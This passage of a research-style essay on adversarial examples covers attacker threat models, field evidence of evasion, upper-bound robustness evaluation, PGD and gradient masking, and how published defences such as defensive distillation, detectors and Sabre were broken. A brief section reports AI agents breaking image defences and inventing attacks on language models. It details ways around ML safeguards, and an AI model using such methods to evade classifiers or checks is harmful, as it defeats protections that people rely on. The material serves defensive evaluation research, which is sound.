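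Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate subsection, arguing that how much of the input space errors fill usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. For a given ε, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each input. Together these versions have zero volume in that space, but most of them fool an undefended network, so an attacker can easily exploit errors that are rare but predictable.

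Which view fits better depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Someone who wants to get any one forbidden picture onto a social network can keep trying different pictures until one gets through or the site bans the account, so every ordinary error by the filter helps. A spammer needs many successes, so a reliable way to disguise messages is worth much more than ordinary errors. If a filter misses 5% of spam, 50,000 out of a million messages get through, but with a reliable disguise nearly all of them could.

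Goodfellow proposes to choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × ordinary accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

Goodfellow gives an example from earlier work with Kannan and Kurakin, which used a ten-step attack within an ℓ∞ limit. One defence, adversarial logit pairing, was better than no defence only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. An adversarially trained model was never the best of the three, however often attackers were present. The threshold depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack could change the ranking.

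### Evidence from practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched for real attackers who used methods from the research literature. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, they found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found decades-old evasion tricks.

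In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much human time an attack takes.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. The database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss an attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems, but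 it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

Attackers can also find the same kinds of errors without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This is slower than using gradients, but it could still defeat a defender who ignored all the research on gradient-based attacks.

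Surveys of practitioners suggest that evasion is uncommon, or at least that few people notice it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who worked with machine learning. About 17% had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but most of their descriptions were vague or concerned other problems, such as data breaches. Only three described evasion. In one case, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. The other two cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders could not access the inputs.

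Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners about this access in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs in only 4.1% of cases. If the attacker did not need to inspect the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published attacks in the paper's comparison needed.

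Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker". But more than a third of the systems in their study were open to some form of evasion, so the risk is not negligible. The figures also cover only the access that practitioners knew about.

The mix of attacks in research papers differs from the mix in reported incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 320 incidents involving AI vendors up to the end of 2024. Model theft and adversarial examples together accounted for less than 10% of them. Yet more than half of 359 papers on AI security and safety were about adversarial examples, poisoned training data or model extraction. The paper also looked at which security flaws 264 vendors invite outsiders to report. Only four explicitly accepted reports of adversarial examples, and one explicitly refused them.

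Age checks are a recent example of evasion. Some websites use software that estimates a visitor's age from an image of their face. According to CaraComp's *How to Bypass Age Verification* (2026), some teenagers fool it with image filters or a fake moustache. More often they avoid the software by using a VPN (which can make them appear to be in another country) or finding a site that never asks their age. CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has an interest in making other checks look weak.

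Sometimes a child may not even need a moustache to fool an age check. CaraComp's *Age Verification for Online Safety Act* (2026) describes a 12-year-old whose face scan gave an age of 15. Rijo's *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026) cites an average error of 3.08 years in measurements by NIST, the US standards institute. An error of three years is therefore about what one would expect from an ordinary scan, and a child who simply tries the check is carrying out a test set attack.

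### Safeguards outside the classifier

If attackers can choose among so many methods, making the classifier robust to one of them may not be the best use of a defender's money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. For example, a voice assistant can announce every command it receives so that its owner notices a hidden one. The iPhone's face lock measures depth as well as taking a picture, which makes a flat photograph less useful to a thief.

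Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which consist of several layers. The early layers block attacks that depend on sending large numbers of queries, and deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. The system also delays its response, so attackers cannot easily tell which change helped them. A spammer has to get past all the layers, which takes more than fooling one neural network.

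Raff and colleagues use a simple model to work out when a robust classifier is worth having. Let A be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, while the robust one makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two classifiers break even when

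(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust classifier is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points, which means that its accuracy must stay above 94.05%. This leaves out the extra cost of training it.

Robustness is justified at a much lower rate of attack if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may still pay it back, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. Suppose robustness lowers accuracy by five percentage points. If a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary error, attacks would have to make up 5.3% of inputs to justify that loss. If it does 100 times as much damage, one attack in about 1,800 inputs is enough.

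The model also treats p as fixed, although attackers will probably return to a system they have learned to fool. A low rate of attacks today is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary classifier will remain cheaper. But the model also overstates the benefit of paying for a robust classifier, because no existing one stops every attack. Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models where an attack is realistic and no simpler remedy works.

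### Small perturbations as a research problem

Many researchers would reply that small perturbations are worth studying even if no attacker needs them. A network whose prediction changes when every pixel shifts by an invisible amount has learned something different from what people wanted, and knowing why is useful. Szegedy and colleagues first presented adversarial examples as a puzzling property of deep networks. Goodfellow adds, in a footnote to Gilmer and colleagues' paper, that basic research on small perturbations may later help with realistic security problems.

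Some evidence supports this reply. Ilyas and colleagues studied small perturbations and found that classifiers use patterns people cannot see. Gaziv and colleagues brought a network closer to human perception by training it against such perturbations. Errors of this kind can also cause trouble without an attacker. A program that generates thousands of designs and keeps those a classifier rates highest will tend to collect designs that the classifier overrates.

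Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Researchers may still learn something about neural networks from a defence that gains robustness in a norm ball but loses ordinary accuracy. As a security measure, though, it is justified only if there is a plausible attacker whom the added robustness would stop and the lower accuracy would not help.

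If researchers replaced the norm ball with the set of changes a real attacker could make, they would again have to specify which changes count. Nobody has a formal test for whether an altered video of a boxing match is still watchable, or whether a disguise looks like a real face. No such test is needed if the attacker can submit any input at all, but the right answers would still be undefined.

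## Why testing against attacks gives only one-sided evidence

The norm ball defines an exact goal, despite its faults, but the ball around a single photograph contains far too many images to check one by one. Researchers therefore usually run an attack that searches the ball for an error. If the attack finds one, the classifier has failed on that image. If it finds none, there may be no errors, or the search may have missed them.

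### An upper bound on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change. For a model h and images x with labels y, it is

R = E[min over x′ of 1(h(x′) = y)]

Here x′ ranges over every input within ε of x, and 1(…) equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is the average over the test images. A single error within ε of an image makes the minimum 0 for that image.

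As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, computing this minimum exactly is usually intractable. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack A, which returns a single input A(x) from the ball:

R_A = E[1(h(A(x)) = y)]

Since A(x) is one of the inputs that the minimum covers, R cannot exceed R_A. Every attack, however poor, therefore gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but no attack gives a lower bound, which requires a proof. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between true and measured risk a model's "obscurity" to the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how, in practice, "robust accuracy" often means accuracy under one fixed attack, and this usage hides the gap.

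Suppose a defence scores 60% on 1,000 images under one attack and 5% under a better one. Its accuracy on those images under the strongest possible attack is at most 5%, and may be zero. The 60% was a correct measurement of accuracy under the first attack, but the 5% result gives a tighter upper limit.

The first attack may still have broken some of the 50 images that survived the second. If it broke 10 of them, the bound falls to 4%. Two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy could together reduce it to zero, if they fail on different images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as correct only if it survives every attack.

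Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure than robustness. If a model gets 95% of 10,000 random photographs right, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, and more photographs would shrink it. The error from a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding more test images does not reduce it.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as an update rule:

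xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

- xₜ is the altered image after t steps.
- L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the list of its slopes with respect to the pixels, as in the fast gradient sign method.
- The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by the same amount.
- α is the size of one step.
- Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the norm ball back to the nearest permitted value.

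Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100, the limit is 8 levels and α is 2. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, four steps take the pixel to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the slope then changes sign because other pixels have moved, the next step takes it to 106. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step with α = ε, so it would have moved the pixel the full 8 levels at once. Repeated steps work better because the attacker can recompute the slopes as the image changes.

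The search can still stop at a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher peak exists elsewhere in the ball. Attackers therefore restart it from random points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found many separate peaks of very similar height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and compared this with cryptography's practice of considering only computationally efficient attackers. The comparison overstates the evidence for PGD, which comes from experiments on particular networks, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out isolated higher peaks.

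Even the highest peak may be the wrong place to look, because the loss is only a stand-in for the error. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an example with three classes in which the loss is greatest at a point that the network classifies correctly. Some made-up probabilities show how this can happen:

| | True class | Second class | Third class | Loss | Label |
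|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.92 | Right |
| Point B | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.80 | Wrong |

The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so an attack that maximises it selects point A and misses the error at B. Uesato and colleagues instead minimise the true class's score minus the highest other score. This difference is negative exactly when the predicted label is wrong, so their attack would select B.

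### Gradient masking

PGD also fails if the gradient gives it no useful direction. Goodfellow and Papernot explain this with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* A classifier gives a photograph a 99.9% probability of showing an aeroplane and a 0.1% probability of showing a cat. Tiny changes to the photograph shift these probabilities slightly, so an attacker can tell which changes make "cat" more likely. Now suppose the classifier outputs only its top label, "aeroplane". A tiny change doesn't alter the label, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

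But the classifier still gives the same wrong label to every image it mislabelled before, so the true robust accuracy R is unchanged, while the measured R_A has risen to the model's ordinary accuracy. This is called gradient masking, and it also hid errors in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks.

The attacker can get around the masking by sending inputs to the classifier, recording its labels, and training a substitute network to reproduce them. The substitute has a usable gradient, so the attacker runs PGD on it and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the original classifier. Many of them work because adversarial examples often fool more than one network.

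How well these attacks work depends on the substitute. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine of them on 66 defended CIFAR-10 models. The best attack using ordinary networks as substitutes lowered average accuracy by 4.61 percentage points, while the best using a defended network lowered it by 17.19 points. Earlier benchmarks used only ordinary substitutes, so they made defended models look safer than they were.

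Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can mask gradients, with a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients.** A defence might round every pixel before classification, which makes the slope zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the full defence to get its answer, but computes the slopes as if the rounding step had left the image unchanged. The slopes are slightly wrong but usually good enough.
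- **Random gradients.** If the defence randomly resizes each image, the slopes differ from run to run. The attacker averages them over many runs.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** A defence that repeatedly processes an image before classifying it behaves like an extremely deep network, whose slopes can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the slopes stay usable.

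Gradient masking can also be accidental. Goodfellow and Papernot report that networks trained against one-step attacks developed flatter gradients, so adversarial examples made on another network often fooled them when a direct attack did not.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

All these workarounds require the attacker to know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations should always assume attackers have this knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the system's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

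An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how its authors build one. They read the defence's paper and source code for reasons it might fail, and write a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed. Then they choose a method to minimise it, run the attack, and use what they learn to start again. This process takes judgement, so no fixed set of attacks can replace it.

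Biggio and Roli describe a case in which an unsuitable attack made a detector look secure. In 2013 the security researchers Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it. They suggested that the detector's complicated transformation of its inputs was too hard to invert. But their attack was suited to linear detectors, and an attacker could evade a nonlinear one by following the gradient, without inverting the transformation. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method themselves to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

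### Who moves first

An adaptive attack is possible only if the defender has already committed to a model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first. Any fixed procedure for altering images produces some distribution of altered images, so the defender can collect samples and train a model to classify or detect them. If the attacker instead uses the finished model to design the changes, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

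Fenaux and colleagues' results make it possible to put numbers on this. In one of their games, the defender chooses between an ordinary and a defended ImageNet model, and the attacker chooses which kind to use as a substitute. The table gives the defender's average error rate under one attack:

| | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

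If the defender openly chooses first, the attacker matches the choice, so the defender's best option is the defended model, with an error rate of 36.41%. If the attacker openly chooses first, the defender does the opposite, and the attacker can achieve an error rate of at most 34.84%. When neither knows the other's choice, both do best by choosing at random with suitable odds, and the average error rate is 36.07%. Choosing openly first, rather than in secret, raised the defender's error rate in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. The attacker here learns only whether the model is defended, while an attacker who can inspect the whole model has much more to adapt to.

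In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) considers this the natural model for security, because attackers are assumed to observe the defender's strategy. Its example is a ranger who commits to a patrol plan before poachers decide where to go. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses the same order for a classifier and the people it classifies, who change their data in response. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) reverses the order, so the attacker moves first and the defender then strengthens the detection algorithm.

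Biggio and Roli call this second pattern reactive defence, and spam is their example. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images and with lists of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders trained classifiers on low-level visual features. In each round, defenders could study real examples of the attack, but only after spammers had used it.

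In proactive defence, before releasing a system, designers model the attacker, simulate attacks and fix the weaknesses that allow serious damage. This is adaptive evaluation by the defender. It can prevent the first round of losses, but designers can simulate only the attacks they think of, and real attackers can adapt after release.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Some test results are impossible for an attack that always finds an error when there is one. Athalye and colleagues list five that suggest masked gradients:

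| Result | Why a perfect attack would not give it |
|---|---|
| One step finds more errors than many steps | The longer search is more thorough |
| An attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can | The better-informed attacker could run the same attack |
| Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none | Those errors were there to find |
| A larger ε does not produce more errors | The larger ball contains the whole of the smaller one |
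| Some images survive even with no limit on the change | The attacker could substitute a picture of something else |

In the first two rows, a stronger attacker appears to do worse. The model's errors can't explain this, so the stronger attack must be failing for some other reason.

Carlini and colleagues add further checks. If doubling the number of attack steps reveals more errors, the search stopped too early. Generally 100 to 1,000 steps are enough for CIFAR-10, but one evaluation needed a million. Accuracy should also fall to the level of random guessing when the ℓ∞ limit is 0.5, because an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey.

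Passing these checks does not show that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

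*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports such checks for a recent defence. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.81% under an attack that uses no gradients and, as expected, lower (76.63%) under a version of AutoAttack that uses them. Accuracy under PGD kept falling as the attack took more steps, reaching 76.10% at 100 steps. The paper treats this as a good sign because the attack had not got stuck early. But by Carlini and colleagues' standard, accuracy should eventually level off, and until it does, more steps would lower it further. The paper says that stronger adaptive attacks may also lower it.

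### Why a score lasts only until someone searches better

A published defence is a fixed target. Its designers stop testing when they publish, but anyone can go on studying the code for years with methods that did not exist at the time. As Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker needs only one way around a defence, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed. (Refuting a reported score takes more than one altered image, because, as Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a score below 100% already allows for some failures. In the invented example, it would take 401 failures among the 1,000 images to refute the 60%.)

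Carlini and colleagues say that when a better attack lowers a defence's score from 99% to 80%, later papers should cite 80%, because the original result is wrong. They also estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. A score may therefore have stood for years only because nobody has tried hard to lower it.

Testing a defence against attacks takes less and less human effort. For their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences unaided. In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the defences in real research code. In the conference version later that year, a combination of agents broke 37%. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also invented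 attack algorithms for language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones, and proposes that any new defence should at least be tested against such automated searches.

In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) attribute the continuing arms race to the lack of a reliable standard for evaluation. That problem remains even when perturbations are limited to a norm ball, because an attack can only show that a defence has failed.

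## The record of defences proposed and broken

Researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective by early 2025, according to AutoAdvExBench, by Carlini and colleagues. The designers of these defences mostly wanted a classifier to withstand any change within a stated norm limit. That goal is exact, and they seldom disagreed with their critics about the right label for an image. They usually went wrong by testing their defences with attacks that were too weak.

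### Defensive distillation

Papernot and others proposed an early and influential defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It works as follows:

1. Train a network that divides its scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image, such as an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of a 1.
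3. Train a second network on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with T set to 1.

The designers expected these softer labels to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and reported that the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler reason for the drop. During training, the second network learns to produce scores about T times larger than usual, which cancels the division by T. If an ordinary network gives two labels scores of 5 and 0, making both scores a hundred times larger lowers the second label's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer normally rounds to zero. Small changes to the image leave that probability at zero, so the gradient is useless.

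The original attack could also use the raw scores, but then it weighted all score changes equally. Raising a very unlikely label from −100 to −90 counted as much as lowering the leading label from 10 to 0, although only the second change affects the model's answer.

Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and made two other small adjustments. Their attack then produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time. Soon afterwards, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

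### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect altered images and reject them, which seemed easier than classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

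One detector was a digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the attacks designed for the original ten-class network. But when Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for the eleven-class network, all of them succeeded, and the average ℓ2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that altered digits varied in directions where genuine digits hardly varied. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, which are almost always black in genuine digits but which typical attacks brightened slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, genuine and altered images showed no such difference.

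The hardest detector to beat ran the network many times with random neurons switched off, and rejected images whose answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They had to replace their loss function to beat it. A designer who had stopped after the first attack would have reported a fairly successful defence.

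### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Call a detector robust on a photograph if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Suppose someone has a detector that is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels. They can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4 levels without rejecting anything:

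1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph by at most 4 levels. The search in step 2 will find an acceptable image, because the original photograph is within range. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. The same argument covers step 1. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

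For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the search would cover about 10²⁹³¹ images, so the classifier is far too slow to use. Its existence still matters because it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr therefore compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best classifiers' accuracy at half the distance. These are four of the comparisons:

| Dataset and limit for the detector | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
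|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier far better than any known one, though none of the designers had reported building one. The MNIST claim in the first row is especially implausible because 8.9 is much more than the average distance from an image of a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

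Tramèr accepts that a very slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one, which would help defend these detectors, but points to evidence that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. Results for certified detectors and classifiers also match the theorem closely. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

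The comparison can only raise suspicion. The claim made for the detector in the last row of the table was believable, but a better attack had already defeated the detector completely.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. These were all the accepted defences that came without a proof and claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. The table shows some of the results:

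| Defence | Idea | Reported accuracy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turn each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, such as 1111110000 for 0.66 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, but train on altered images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuild the image, for example from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
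| Random resizing | Resize the image at random and add a random border | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replace the image with a similar but more probable one | 46% | 9% |

In each case, the designers' own attack had a weakness. Thermometer encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the special attack its designers wrote handled this badly. They also overlooked a warning sign in their own results, where images designed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack left it at 80%.

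The designers of random resizing tested attacks on a few fixed resizing patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over random patterns. PixelDefend's designers thought its long chain of calculations would stop attackers from computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients by treating the chain as if it left the image unchanged, which was accurate enough for the attack to work.

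Two defences did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their reported accuracy. Adversarial training, in the version of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. A variant that needs less computation kept only about 15% at a limit of 0.015, which its designers had already reported after testing it with a strong attack.

### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

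Designers responded by testing more carefully. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost none had used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Its four authors, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. The designers of ten had tried adaptive attacks, but the four researchers substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Three of them show what went wrong:

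| Defence | Idea | Reported result | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keep only the largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Error-correcting codes | Have many networks answer different yes-or-no questions, and infer the label from the pattern | 57% accuracy | under 5% accuracy |
| The Odds are Odd | Reject images whose scores change unusually under random noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

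The k-Winners-Take-All defence masks gradients by design. Tiny changes to an image switch different neurons on and off, which makes the model's loss jump, so the gradient at one point does not predict the loss nearby. The attackers averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to find the direction in which the loss increased overall.

The error-correcting codes failed because their program applied logarithms and exponentials that should have cancelled but instead caused large rounding errors in the gradient. The designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image solid grey. Accuracy that high at this limit proved that the gradients were masked, but the designers took the falling accuracy curve as evidence that they were not.

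The Odds are Odd is the detector with the believable claim in Tramèr's comparison. It relied on standard attacks producing images that the network classifies with unusually high confidence, or images very close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. The attackers avoided both by choosing a genuine photograph from another class and adjusting their image until the network gave it nearly the same scores as the photograph. The basic attack evaded detection at least 83% of the time. When the attackers also made the scores match under noise, the detector caught none of their images.

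None of these attacks required a new technique. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defence.

### Four versions of Sabre

In a paper accepted by the security conference IEEE S&P for 2024, Diallo and Patras presented Sabre, which filters noise out of an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

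Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the results reported for the defence Sabre could not have come from a working attack. Sabre supposedly kept 92.66% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. On recordings of spoken words, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one.

The cause was a single line of code. The designers had used the workaround for defences without usable gradients, but Sabre's filter did have usable gradients, and the workaround discarded them. When Carlini removed that line, accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then released three further versions, and Carlini defeated each with one small change:

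| Version | Problem with the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It discarded the filter's useful gradients | Restore them | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had gradients that pointed away from errors | Estimate the gradients of the rounding step | 0% |
| Third | A different rounding step had a gradient of zero | Leave out the rounding during the search | 0% |
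| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The second version of Sabre kept some robustness on MNIST, where it rounded every pixel to black or white. Carlini's attack succeeded on 21% of the digits. But in research from 2017, attacks succeeded on 13% when rounding was the only defence, so the rest of Sabre seemed to make the model less robust.

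Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre removes noise from ordinary inputs too, and that it filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which could explain higher accuracy under attack. They accepted that an attacker could in theory succeed at a perturbation limit of 0.5, but said a particular attack might not find the change needed. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and considered attacks designed specifically for Sabre outside the paper's scope.

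This reply changes Sabre's goal from keeping the right label throughout a norm ball to surviving five named attacks, which is a much weaker property. Carlini answers that the original paper never stated this restriction, and that hundreds of papers already meet the weaker goal. Sabre's designers had measured success against the weaker goal, but readers would naturally have taken their scores as evidence for the stronger one.

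### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more carefully reasoned defence later that year. It was inspired by the human eye, which moves constantly and sees objects at different levels of detail. The classifier receives four copies of each photograph at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour.

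They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's earlier layers often still recognise a dog. Their classifier therefore takes a vote among the layers. With a simple average, one badly fooled layer could outweigh the others by giving an extreme score, so they used a rule called CrossMax. It first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes a middling score for each class, such as the third highest, instead of the average.

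Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested this defence with AutoAttack and measured about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. They had further confidence in it because, when they altered an image so that the network classified it as a cat, the changes also looked somewhat like a cat to people, as they usually do for robust networks.

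Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, suspected that the defence masked gradients. They first tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an error nearby. The attack found the error only 60% of the time, so an image on which it failed was not necessarily safe.

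They then trained the defence from its public code and improved the attack one step at a time:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
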